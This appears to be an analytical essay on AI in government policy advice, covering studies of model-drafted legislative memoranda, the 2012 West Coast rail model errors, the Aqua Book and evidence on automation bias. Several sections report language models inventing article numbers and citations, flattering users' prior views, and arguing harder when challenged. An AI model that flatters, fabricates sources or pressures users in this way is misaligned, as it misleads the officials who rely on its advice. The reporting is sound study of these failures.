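In June 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that a "National AI System" would become an advisory member of its cabinet from January 2026. That description could fit anything from a chatbot that summarises cabinet papers to a system that comments on every decision, and it is no evidence that ministers listen to the system. In the United States, ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini draft regulations. The report does not show that any rule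 written by Gemini is in force. American agencies generally have to publish proposed rules for comment, so outsiders would see the draft, though not necessarily the prompts.

Tools also change faster than anyone evaluates them. The Institute for Government recounts that Redbox, another British government chatbot, summarised ideas from an energy regulator's report at a civil service event in 2024. By summer 2025 it had more than 6,000 users, who sent it 30,000 messages a week. By October the government was winding it down, partly because many departments could now use Microsoft's Copilot Chat for free, according to AlgorithmWatch. Any evidence on how well Redbox summarised would be of little use in judging its replacement.

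### Can a model supply the reasons for a law?

Lucau and Voicu, who work for the company GuidingAI, took 15 Romanian legislative proposals and removed the official memorandum explaining the reasons for each one. They told six language models to act as legislative experts and write the most likely memorandum. Each model wrote five memoranda per proposal, for a total of 450. Another language model then compared these with the official texts and scored them from 1 to 5.

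Three models, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-chat and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored about 4.6 for overall closeness. Three versions of Meta's Llama scored between 3.75 and 4.0. The models did best on routine proposals, such as those implementing European directives, and worst on political ones. Scores averaged 3.93 for a proposal to reserve money for a particular religious institution. The real reasons for it lay in Romanian politics, but the models gave generic ones that sounded plausible.

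Claude Haiku's results show why such drafts are hard to check. It scored 4.45 for covering the official arguments but 4.09 for factual accuracy, because it included invented article numbers, wrong dates and non-existent institutional references in otherwise competent text. Lucau and Voicu call this a "competence trap". A reader who sees the expected arguments in the expected order has less reason to look up the article numbers.

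The scores may be unreliable. The judge never gave less than 3. It also tended to give longer texts higher scores, and the three leading models wrote longer texts. The 450 outputs come from only 15 proposals, so the effective sample is much smaller than 450. A more basic problem is that an official memorandum is a government's case for its own bill. Reproducing one perfectly would show that a model can predict what ministers want to say in public, but not that it can advise them on whether the bill is a good idea.

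*Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (Edwards, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing advice. The researchers collected 493 recommendations from 110 reports on British care homes, American foster care and adoption services, and serious incidents involving British children. They gave three models the evidence behind each recommendation and asked each model to write its own. Experts with experience of government policymaking then rated a sample of 240 recommendations written by GPT-4o.

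On a scale of 1 to 3, the experts gave the model-written recommendations about 2.8 for relevance to the evidence and 2.5 for agreement with the original recommendation. They considered about 60% "actionable", meaning an agency could put them into practice. It is hard to judge whether 60% is good, because the experts did not rate the human recommendations in the same way. Prompts written by specialists generally produced better results than generic ones, which is a reason to keep specialists involved even if the aim is to save their time.

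Two annotators had already done the hardest part by reading every report and picking out the relevant passages, typically a few hundred tokens from a document of roughly 8,000 to 13,000. An official would have to make that selection or leave it to the model, and the study doesn't measure how well the model would do. Edwards and colleagues also put invented facts outside the study's scope. They suggest that the high relevance scores indicate there were few, but that doesn't follow, because an invented statistic can be highly relevant.

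Their findings also bear on the Romanian study. Two of the three models they used as judges favoured text those models had written themselves, and no automatic score agreed closely with the experts. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested in both studies, so the exact scores are out of date, but judging such text by machine may remain difficult.

### Groupthink, with and without a chatbot

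Bad policy advice long predates AI. Laura Gilbert led a data-science team in Downing Street and later headed the Incubator for AI. In *How AI can transform policymaking* (2026), she recalls several occasions when four men from the same school settled a policy in Downing Street overnight, over pizza and beer, for announcement in the morning. In her view, when policies fail, it is nearly always because nobody asked the questions that would have exposed their flaws.

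Her main example is the British government's £3.7 billion reform of probation in 2014, which split the service in two and paid 21 private companies partly by results, without a pilot. But reoffending figures take two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute them to a particular company. The justice ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in benefits, but the number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost another £467 million. A chatbot could have asked how the ministry would measure the results without facing the career risk that an official might.

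The problem with this example is that probation staff did oppose the reform, and the parliamentary spending watchdog warned in 2016 that the payment model could not work. Ministers had the right questions and went ahead anyway, so an objection from a language model would probably not have stopped them either.

Gilbert's other example is more persuasive. In April 2022 the ministry told prison staff to stop calling prisoners "residents", partly because it said such language damaged public confidence. Gilbert could find no polling on what the public thought of the word. However, 60 years of research on how labels affect people after prison had produced mixed but relevant results. If nobody had looked for this research, a language model with a good search tool could have found it in minutes.

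AlgorithmWatch fears that chatbots will also create groupthink. If officials across a department put similar questions to similar models, they will get similar answers, and apparent agreement among colleagues may be one model's output repeated. No individual reviewer can detect this, because each sees only one of the answers. If Gilbert's four men had used a chatbot and told it what they wanted, it might well have produced advice that supported them.

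Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, objects to AI-written drafts even when they contain no errors. "Writing is thinking. Reading is thinking," she told Dunn. A court may have to decide a case on a single word of a law, so somebody should have chosen that word with care. Dunn also asked Simon Case, formerly Britain's most senior civil servant, about AI-written laws. Case wondered why anyone would resist something that could "save vast amounts of time".

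Case is surely right about some of the work, such as reformatting a table or updating cross-references. Bender's point is strongest where the official does not yet know what to recommend, because people often discover that an argument doesn't hold together when they try to write it down. Officials could change the usual order of work by writing the first draft themselves and then asking a model for objections, missing evidence and groups they had forgotten. That would give Gilbert the awkward questions while leaving officials to do the thinking that Bender wants to protect. It would also save less time, so a busy department may not do it.

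### Five principles and one briefing

Fourie and colleagues, who are at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, propose a working practice for officials under the acronym CRAFT:

| Principle | Practice |
|---|---|
| Control | Decide what the model is for, choose it deliberately, and stay able to do the work without it |
| Rigour | Check its output against original sources and expert judgement |
| Accountability | Name a person who answers for each decision it contributes to |
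| Fairness | Ask who or what it has under-represented, and look for them elsewhere |
| Transparency | Disclose where and how it was used, in more detail the more it shaped the substance |

They report no test of the principles, but the briefing on identity cards suggests how the principles would work. Suppose Parlex produces a page with ten citations. Under the principle of rigour, the official opens each one and reads the speech around it. At five minutes each, this takes 50 minutes, a good part of the time Parlex was supposed to save. The check should catch a misquotation or an invented figure, but it will not reveal that the debates of the 2000s are missing, because the page does not cite them.

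An official applying the principle of control might discover that the tool's coverage starts in 2020, if they still know how to search Hansard directly and have time to do so. The principle of fairness is more likely to help them discover this, because asking what the tool has left out gives them a reason to look up its coverage. The same question might also lead them to consider people without smartphones, whose difficulties with a digital card may hardly feature in parliamentary speeches. But the fairness principle works only if they ask about missing documents as well as missing social groups.

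If a named official is accountable for a briefing, the minister can later ask that official why it missed something, but nobody outside the department gains a right to ask. To answer, the official would need the kind of record that Mustacchi wants central banks to keep, in this case the search terms, the retrieved passages and the original summary.

Fourie and colleagues set a decent example of transparency by disclosing that they used a language model to help collect and synthesise their sources, to criticise parts of the text, to draft the table of principles and to assist with the final edit. The minister would learn much less from a label reading "prepared with AI". For the identity-card briefing, the most useful disclosure would be a one-line note that the search covered only debates since 2020.

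## How to check a model's recommendation

In October 2012 the British government cancelled the award of a rail contract after officials found errors in the model behind it. The model contained no AI, but the failure led to the guidance that British departments now use to check all kinds of models. The case is also a useful example because an inquiry team later tested the model and published what had gone wrong.

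The contract was for running trains between London and Glasgow on the West Coast Main Line. Companies that hold such contracts have little money of their own, so a recession can bankrupt them. If a bid looked risky, the Department for Transport wanted the bidder's parent company to promise a loan. The department's model tested the bid under 500 possible economic futures, and the loan had to be large enough to keep the operator solvent in all but 22 (4.4%) of them.

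On 15 August 2012 the department chose First Group over Virgin, which had run the trains since 1997. Officials discovered the errors while preparing their defence against Virgin's legal action, according to the National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012). Margaret Hodge, who chaired Parliament's spending watchdog, put the cost to taxpayers at £50 million "at the very least" in UK Parliament's *MPs publish report on the West Coast franchise competition*.

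Sam Laidlaw, a member of the Department for Transport's own board, led the inquiry with help from the accountancy firm Ernst & Young. The department's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012) describes two technical mistakes. One was that the model gave its results in 2010 prices, but officials read them as the actual sums that companies would have to pay in later years. At 3% inflation, something that costs £100 in 2010 costs about £156 fifteen years later. This mistake made the loan figures nearly 50% too low, mainly because the contract was so long.

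The other mistake was in how much rail revenue changes with GDP. The model assumed that a 1% fall in GDP would reduce revenue by about 1.4%, but the department had told bidders that it would use 1.8% when adjusting their revenue forecasts. Ernst & Young's tests suggested that, at 1.8%, the loans the department asked for would have left a bankruptcy risk of about 30%.

### Six checks and who can do them

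| Check | Access needed | Skill needed | What a reader of the final report can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace the data | The inputs and a record of their origin | Knowledge of the subject | Look up published figures and check their units, dates and country |
| Reproduce the result | Code, data, settings and version | Programming | Redo the main arithmetic by hand |
| Test it on new cases | Dated forecasts and outcomes, or data the builders held back | Statistics | Compare earlier published forecasts with what happened |
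| Vary the assumptions | A working copy of the model | Modelling, and a sense of which values are plausible | Ask for the answer at two other values |
| Compare a rival method | The same data, or a similar set | Statistics or economics | Look for other published estimates |
| Find the value choices | A list of thresholds and weights | Knowledge of the policy, but no programming | Ask who chose each threshold and why |

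To trace the data, a checker follows each important number back to its source and confirms that it measures what the model uses it to represent. Anyone doing this could have found the price mistake by asking "pounds of which year?" A checker should also find out what the model was built for. The department had built its model to design a scheme for sharing revenue risk with the operator, and the National Audit Office found that the department did no extra checks when it reused the model to set the loans.

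To reproduce a result, a checker runs the same code on the same data and checks whether the numbers match. Writing new code from the model's written description takes more work, but it can reveal that the original code doesn't do what the description says. Neither method will find a wrong assumption. For example, the successful rerun of CovidSim did not test whether its assumed death rate was correct.

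Virgin could do neither, because the department did not give bidders the model. Officials knew that the model's design and assumptions might not stand up to a challenge. They instead issued a one-page "ready reckoner", a table showing roughly how large a loan they might require. They had used the model to produce the table, so a bidder who checked its sums against the table would have reproduced the model's mistakes.

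Builders usually validate a model by dividing their data into three parts: one to fit the model, one to choose between versions, and one for a final test on data not used in the first two steps. They should use the final part only once, because a team that tries enough versions will eventually find one that does well by chance. If each of 20 useless versions has a 5% chance of looking good on the same data, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. An outsider who reads that a model "performed well in testing" can ask how many versions the builders tried.

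The rail model's 500 futures were simulations, so they could not validate the model. Officials could have tested it on the figures for earlier rail contracts to see whether it identified the operators that later failed. There would have been few such cases, and there are none for a policy that no government has tried.

In a sensitivity analysis, a checker should first vary the assumptions one at a time to find out which matter, and then vary them together. If two mistakes each halve a figure, the result is a quarter of what it should be, and correcting only one still leaves it at half the correct value.

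A sensitivity analysis is of little use if its result doesn't reach the people who make the decision. The Department for Transport's inquiry found an undated internal paper, probably from January 2012, about the most important assumption. The paper warned that if revenue followed the economy more closely, the necessary loans would probably be larger than bidders could provide, but the department still used 1.4%.

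A rival method can expose mistakes that all these checks miss, because it does not share the model's structure. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025), a response to Bernanke's review of the Bank of England, recommends using several forecasts instead of one. In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (2025), Aikman, Bidder and colleagues compared the Bank's published ranges with those from their own statistical method. The Bank's ranges were fairly reliable for inflation and less so for economic growth. The rival method did better in some respects, especially for extreme outcomes. Some of the team work at the Bank, so the study was more a comparison of methods than an independent audit.

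On 10 August 2012, five days before the announcement, Virgin also sent ministers a report in which Europa Partners, a corporate finance firm, called the department's approach to risk "structurally flawed". Virgin was a losing bidder with an obvious interest, so officials had reason to be sceptical. But after a review that took at most four days, their main answer was that the department had followed its published process and could not change it without rerunning the competition. That was a reason to keep the process, but it did not show that the loan figures were right.

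The last check is for value judgments that a report presents as facts. A simple test is whether two people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about a number. They could disagree about the discount rate in climate policy, and about the 4.4% limit on bankruptcies, which depends on how much risk taxpayers should bear in return for higher payments from the operator.

In the rail decision, a committee of senior officials also departed from the published method and set the loans partly by its own judgement, at £190 million for First Group and £40 million for Virgin. Officials chose Virgin's figure partly because they thought such a large contract should have some loan. The minister then received a written account that misdescribed how the committee had reached First Group's figure, so she did not know there was a judgement to question.

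Laidlaw's team had the skill and access to find all this. Its independence was weaker, since Laidlaw had attended the meeting that approved the tender documents. The team also could not compel anyone to produce documents, and had to finish without a full search of officials' emails.

### Why three years of forecasts prove little

Many forecasts come with a range that should contain the outcome 68% of the time, like the one from the ECB's inflation model. Over three years of quarterly forecasts, such a range should contain the outcome in about 8 of the 12 quarters. Suppose it does so in only 5. If the quarters are independent of each other, the chance that a sound model would do this badly or worse is

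$$\sum_{k=0}^{5} \binom{12}{k}\, 0.68^{k}\, 0.32^{12-k} \approx 0.05$$

An auditor who flags a model at 5 or fewer will therefore wrongly flag a sound model about one time in 20, a common standard in statistics.

Many bad models would pass this check. An overconfident model whose "68%" range contains the outcome only half the time will score 6 or more in 61% of three-year periods, so the auditor will usually miss the fault. If a score of 6 also raised the alarm, the auditor would catch the bad model 61% of the time but would wrongly flag a sound model 15% of the time.

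The test would work much better with ten years of forecasts, though few forecasters leave a model unchanged for that long. With 40 quarters and an alarm at 22 or fewer, the auditor would catch the overconfident model nearly 80% of the time and wrongly flag a sound one about 6% of the time.

In practice the evidence is even weaker, because misses come in clusters. A forecaster who makes a year-ahead forecast every quarter may miss four times in a row because of one jump in energy prices. Twelve quarterly forecasts may then provide no more information than three or four independent tests.

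Bank of England staff have the same difficulty, although their evaluation software comes with about two million records of forecasts and data. *Learning from forecast errors* explains that the usual statistical tests can't detect much from a few recent errors. A longer sample can also mislead, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out when averaged. For example, the Bank's forecasts of wage growth one and two years ahead were too high before the pandemic and too low after it. The staff therefore also test a moving window of 16 quarters. Each window contains less evidence, and testing many windows makes a false alarm more likely, so they apply a stricter threshold.

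After three years, an auditor has only twelve quarters of outcomes to check, and no amount of skill, access or legal power can add more. A good auditor can learn more by measuring how far outcomes fell outside the model's ranges, or by testing the model on older data as if it had been running then. The auditor could also examine the model's assumptions directly, which doesn't require waiting for outcomes. But with so few quarters, the range test can usually justify at most a finding of no fault, which a minister should not take to mean that the model works.

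### Asking a chatbot the same thing twice

Language models need further checks because their answers can depend on chance, the wording of the question and what the user seems to want. Most of these checks need no programming.

The easiest check is to repeat the question in a new conversation. Suppose a chatbot supports a ban on a product in 80% of its answers and opposes it in the other 20%. An official who asks once will probably see only support. An official who asks ten times has an 89% chance of seeing at least one answer against the ban. Ten matching answers would suggest that the chatbot is consistent, but its answer could still be wrong.

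Next, the official should reword the question. "Should the government ban this product?" and "Should the government continue to allow this product?" ought to produce compatible advice, and so should two versions that list the options in different orders. The official should also remove any assumptions from the question, such as Peter Kyle's assumption that small businesses were slow to adopt AI.

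To test for flattery, the official can tell the chatbot in five conversations that the minister favours the ban and in another five that the minister opposes it, keeping every other word the same. AlgorithmWatch's two emails about AI regulation differed in other wording too. Suppose five of the ten answers support the ban, all from the conversations in which the minister favours it. If the stated preference made no difference, that split would occur only once in 252 times. The official should then throw the draft away, because the minister's opinion produced it.

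The official should also open every source that the draft cites, because a sample can easily miss the false ones. If two of 40 citations are invented and the official checks ten at random, there is a 56% chance of missing both. The official should then check that each real source supports the claim it is cited for.

Omissions are the hardest errors to find. The best check is for a colleague who hasn't seen the draft to search for evidence separately. Comparing the two searches also gives a rough estimate of how many documents both missed. Suppose the chatbot finds 25 relevant documents and the colleague finds 20, with 10 on both lists. The chatbot has found half of the colleague's documents. If it has also found half of all the relevant documents, there are about 50 in total. The two searches found 35 of them, so about 15 are still missing. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent.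 If both used Parlex, they would miss the same older debates and the estimate would be too low.

Someone who has only the published briefing can open its sources and search for omissions. To repeat or reverse the question, they also need the original prompt, the documents the system retrieved and access to the same version of the model.

### When the supplier changes the model or withholds its data

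A supplier can update a language model without changing the product's name, so the results of a test in March may not hold for the answers it gives in June. A department can ask the supplier for a fixed version and advance notice of changes, and record the version and settings with each piece of advice. It can also keep a private set of questions with known answers and run them after every update.

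Somebody has to compare the old and new versions' answers on such a test one by one, because the total score is not enough. Both versions might get 90 questions out of 100 right, while the new one fails all ten questions about the powers of the Scottish Parliament.

Once a supplier withdraws an old version of a model, nobody can rerun it to check its advice, and an auditor has only the department's records. If the model's weights are downloadable, the department can avoid this problem by keeping its own copy. A substantial update to a forecasting model also restarts the count of quarters.

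When a supplier withholds its training data, outsiders cannot trace where an answer came from. Validation is also weaker, because testers cannot tell whether the model has already seen the test questions or, as with the Czech central bank's chatbots, the events it is supposed to predict. Testers can avoid this problem by using unpublished questions or events that happened after the model was trained. But they cannot then use the long record of past recessions and epidemics that makes other models easier to test. The supplier could run the missing checks itself, but they would not be independent.

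### From the rail contract to the Aqua Book

Within weeks of the cancellation, the heads of the civil service asked Nicholas Macpherson, the most senior official at the Treasury, to review how the government checked its models. HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013) found that departments were using hundreds of models to influence policy and that checking varied widely, sometimes without good reason. Macpherson did not assess whether individual models were sound.

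He made eight recommendations. He said every "business critical" model should have checks in proportion to its risks, and officials should say so if there is no time for them. One named senior official should be responsible for each model. Important submissions to ministers should summarise what checks officials have done, how much outside experts have challenged the model, and whether its users understand its main assumptions. Such a submission might have warned the rail minister, if the officials who wrote it had known about the problems and been candid.

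The review led to the Aqua Book, the British government's guide to checking analysis, first published in 2015. The current edition, *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), assigns four roles:

| Role | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Commissioner | Asks for the analysis, explains what it is for, and accepts it as fit for that purpose |
| Analyst | Designs the analysis, carries it out and tests it |
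| Assurer | Reviews the analyst's tests, adds others if necessary and reports errors |
| Approver | Examines the work of both and confirms that the checks were adequate |

One person can hold several roles in a quick or simple project, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people. The guide also describes a log that lists each assumption with its effect, its reliability, who made it and who signed it off. In the rail case, such a log would have listed the 1.4% and the 4.4% separately, each with a name.

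The assurer is independent of the analyst, but not necessarily of the department or of a minister who wants a particular answer. For complex and risky work, the guide suggests an external review, for example by academics or the Government Actuary's Department, but does not always require one.

The 2025 edition adds advice on AI, which it usually treats as a "black box", meaning a model whose workings people cannot see or easily understand, including models that a company keeps secret. The guide therefore puts more weight on the design of the analysis and on experts who check the output. Analysts should plan how to test the model on data it has not seen, and compare the output of generative AI with answers known to be correct. They should also consider automatic alarms for unexpected behaviour, and decide in advance when to retrain the model. Even an unchanged model can get worse as conditions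 become less like those in its training data, so the guide suggests regular reports to the commissioner on the model's "health".

Nearly all of the guide's advice on AI is worded as "should" or "may". The guide reserves "shall" for what is compulsory, and "should" means that officials must either follow the advice or explain why they didn't. The advice includes assessing the quality of the data behind any pre-trained model. Analysts usually can't do this for a commercial chatbot because the supplier does not release the data, so they can only record that fact. The guide refers readers to separate guidance on AI, but does not itself mention the checks that a chatbot's policy briefing needs most, which are rewording the prompt, reversing the user's preference and searching for omitted evidence.

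Serious errors have continued since Macpherson's review. The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) reports that NHS Test and Trace underestimated the demand for Covid tests in September 2020, so people waited longer for results and the service had to limit the number of tests. More recently, the Department for Education's own checks missed an error in its school funding figures for 2024–25. According to the Government Analysis Function, the department then commissioned and published an independent review, which praised the team for taking responsibility. These cases don't prove that the guidance has failed, because errors that assurers catch in time rarely become public.

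## Whether officials and politicians correct bad advice

Every check in the Aqua Book depends on somebody noticing an error and being willing to overrule the model. Researchers have tested how well people do this, mostly in medicine, policing and the courts. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises studies of pilots, doctors and soldiers, which suggest that people are especially likely to skip the check when they have a lot else to think about, as ministers usually do.

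Green (2021) explains in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that automation bias takes two forms. A reviewer may follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, or fail to act because the system raised no alarm. For example, a minister might approve a scheme because an AI-drafted briefing mentions no legal risk.

People can also reject good advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes "algorithm aversion", a preference for human judgement even when the evidence clearly shows the algorithm is more accurate. Selective adherence means following advice when it fits what one already believes. It is hard to spot because someone who accepts some recommendations and rejects others seems to be using their judgement.

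### Dutch civil servants and predictions about teachers

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration in Haifa and Amsterdam, looked for both biases in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. The second and third experiments also varied the teacher's ethnic background.

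| Participants | Did they follow the algorithm more than the expert? | Did they follow advice more when it fitted a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public | No | Not tested |
| 904 members of the public | No | Yes, whoever gave the advice |
| 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

In the second experiment, participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This did not happen among the civil servants. They took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, using a risk-scoring algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may simply differ from the public, or the earlier result may have been due to chance.

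The finding on automation bias shows only that participants did not trust a machine more than a person. They could still have accepted bad advice from both. The advice was also just a prediction, and a page of fluent argument may be harder to resist. In a later research agenda, *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc still want researchers to take such biases seriously.

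### A wrong answer with a convincing source

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a language model that cites its sources. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw the model's answer, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. The share of correct answers rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

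In 48 cases a doctor was right at first and the model was wrong. When doctors thought that none of the sources supported the model's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought that at least one source supported it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the doctors rated the sources themselves, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. The result is still a reason for caution about relying on citation checks, because an official who opens a source and finds a real, relevant document may become more confident in a wrong conclusion.

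Explanations do not seem to ensure that people correct bad AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when the system showed them a visual explanation. Green reviews earlier experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations. He also reports that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

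The evidence on time pressure is more mixed. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images. AI advice improved their estimates overall, but the rate of automation bias, in which wrong advice overturned a correct estimate, was 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the errors worse. According to *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), pathologists normally followed the AI more closely when its advice was near their own first estimate, which resembles selective adherence. This pattern weakened under time pressure, possibly because they began to accept the advice whether or not it was near their estimate.

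The experiment closest to policy work took place at the Central Bank of Ireland. In *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*, Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025) recruited 143 staff. Each chose either to answer questions about an insurer's financial report or to analyse a large insurance dataset. A random half of each group could use a tool built on GPT-4o.

With the report, the AI users took 33 minutes on average and scored 2.21 out of 4, while the unaided group took 50 minutes and scored 1.89. Some of the gain in score came from the marking. On two questions, a quarter or more of the unaided group wrote little more than "yes" or "no" and got almost no credit, while the AI users nearly always wrote more. The weakest staff gained most. But the AI users did worse on questions that required collecting information from across the document, which is a large part of a policy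 adviser's job.

With the dataset, the AI users scored 32.3 out of 40 and the others 36.5. Most people in this group were good with data, since 49 out of 67 had got full marks in a preliminary test, but they still submitted wrong answers. The AI tool may have been less suited to the task than the unaided group's spreadsheet, which had ready-made summary tables, but the AI users either didn't notice the tool's mistakes or couldn't fix them. About a quarter of the volunteers dropped out. The size of the effect is also out of date, because newer models are much better at this kind of analysis.

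### Rules that put a person in charge

Green collected 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that a person keeps discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all three approaches have little basis in evidence. A department can get round the first by having someone approve every output. Discretion often makes decisions worse, because people are bad at telling which recommendations to override. The documents that call for meaningful involvement do not define it precisely, and the features they suggest, such as explanations, have mostly failed in experiments.

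A government usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff do, then asks the same staff to find its mistakes. This is difficult partly because, as Green points out, judging a prediction can be harder than making one.

His more important argument is that such rules can make a bad system acceptable. A supplier can sell its product as more accurate than people, then answer critics by saying that a person checks every result. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false facial-recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, as did the police chief, who had himself said it was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators had been careless, but their superiors had chosen the system. A government department could likewise buy a weak forecasting tool for policy advice because "ministers decide", then blame the official who failed to spot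 a bad forecast.

Green wants oversight to start before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to give a written justification for using it, with evidence that the proposed human checks work, and could not go ahead until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. He thinks an agency should improve or stop using a system that nobody trusts without frequent overrides.

Green's criticism of untested rules is right, but he may underrate reviewers who have good information of their own. He mentions the best counterexample himself, from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. They overrode many of the score's errors, presumably helped by knowing what the caller had said, which the score could not fully reflect. Similarly, an official who knows an industry well may be able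 to correct a briefing about it, but a minister who has only the briefing cannot.

### Questioning a chatbot

A minister who doubts a briefing can ask the official who wrote it to defend it, but asking a chatbot to defend its own advice is riskier. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

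A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved opinions by about 10 points, compared with about 7 for a 200-word message from the same model. Around 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. Telling the models to use facts and evidence added more than two points, while giving them personal information about the participants added less than half a point on average.

The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but those claims were also less accurate. When told to focus on information, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims probably did not make the models more persuasive, because telling a model to invent facts did not make it more convincing. In the most persuasive combination of model and instructions, a conversation contained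 about 22 claims, of which six or seven were wrong. If each claim took five minutes to check, a minister's office would need nearly two hours to check a nine-minute conversation.

Departments do not normally instruct their chatbots to persuade anyone, and paid survey participants may hold weaker views than politicians, so the danger for a minister is probably smaller than these figures suggest. But a model may argue its case without being told to. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 management consultants who used GPT-4 on a business problem. When they challenged its analysis, it argued harder instead of reconsidering. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model sometimes gave them large amounts of data they had not requested. Downes, an education researcher, objects that the model dates from 2023 and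 that the problem may not have had a correct answer, in which case defending an analysis is reasonable. Both points are fair, and current models may behave differently.

Chatbots can also be too agreeable. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, with 10,000 language-model interactions in total. The model's advice disproportionately favoured what they were already inclined to do. So a minister who asks an open question may get a flattering answer, then meet resistance when disputing it. Hila Lifshitz, who co-wrote the study of consultants, told MIT Sloan that such systems start by anchoring on what the user first says.

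People who know that a chatbot flatters still can't fully correct for it. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* shows this with a mathematical model of an adviser that aims both to be accurate and to please. Suppose it replies "the evidence supports your policy" whenever the evidence is anywhere from weakly against to strongly in favour. A minister who understands this will not take the reply at face value, but still can't tell where in that range the evidence lies. A naive minister will mistake the flattery for evidence. It would be better to end the conversation and ask a person to check the two or three claims the decision depends on.

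### Compared with whom?

Defenders of AI advice reasonably reply that officials make mistakes without it, and that human advisers make mistakes too. The Dutch participants treated an expert's bad prediction much like an algorithm's, and several people missed the rail model's errors when no AI was involved. The New Zealand Initiative's *Smart Support for Councillors* (2025), from a think tank that favours giving councillors AI tools, points out that part-time councillors often receive hundreds of pages a few days before a vote and get no independent advice. Without an AI summary, even an imperfect one, they may vote on a report they have not read.

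So the useful comparison is between whole processes. Suppose an AI system is wrong in a share $e$ of cases. A reviewer corrects a share $c$ of its errors, but also replaces a share $f$ of its right answers with wrong ones. The error rate after review is

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)f$$

The counts in the dermatology study imply that the model was wrong in 12.5% of cases. Doctors using it corrected 34% of its errors but gave a wrong final answer in 10% of the cases where it was right, usually because they kept their own first answer. Their overall error rate was therefore 17.4%, lower than the 29.2% for doctors working alone but higher than the model's. *AI Consilium* describes trials of other medical tasks in which doctors with AI also did no better than AI alone.

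The more accurate an AI system is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on its advice. If the system is wrong 5% of the time and the reviewer corrects half of its errors, review reduces the total number of errors only if the reviewer wrongly changes fewer than about 2.6% of the right answers.

A department should therefore measure what its reviewers add instead of assuming that review always helps. Governments still have reasons to keep the reviewer. The formula counts every error equally, but preventing one disastrous policy can outweigh spoiling many trivial answers. Somebody also has to answer to parliament for the decision.

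### From patients to policies

None of these experiments tested ministers with AI-drafted policy advice, and ministers could correct more or fewer errors than the people tested. A doctor in an experiment decides alone, while advice to a minister passes through several people. If three reviewers each independently caught 30% of the errors, together they would catch about 66%. They would catch far fewer if each assumed that the others had checked, or if all three used the same chatbot.

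Politicians may also be more careful because they have to defend their decisions in public. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites evidence that such accountability reduces automation bias, and suggests that it matters for elected decision-makers. The effect presumably depends on whether politicians expect questions about the advice itself. They may not know that a machine wrote it. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of public-sector workers in several countries, found that they mostly take up tools such as ChatGPT on their own, not through their institution. Frontline staff used the tools at least as much as others but knew less about the rules.

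However, some features of policy advice make errors harder to catch. The researchers could tell who was wrong because their experiments had answer keys, but no answer key exists for a new tax. Selective adherence may also be stronger in politics, where people have publicly committed themselves to a position, although the Dutch experiments tested ethnic stereotypes, not party loyalty.

Forecasting is a little closer to policy work. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made a forecast about a municipal task, saw advice and then revised their forecast. When two AI systems advised them, they gave about a third of the weight to their own first forecast. With that weighting, an official who first expects 100 applications for a grant and then sees both systems predict 160 would settle on 140. This limits the damage if the systems are wrong, but only if the official makes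 an estimate before seeing theirs. Green mentions experiments in which people used algorithms better when they were asked to make a provisional decision first. A department could easily adopt this habit.

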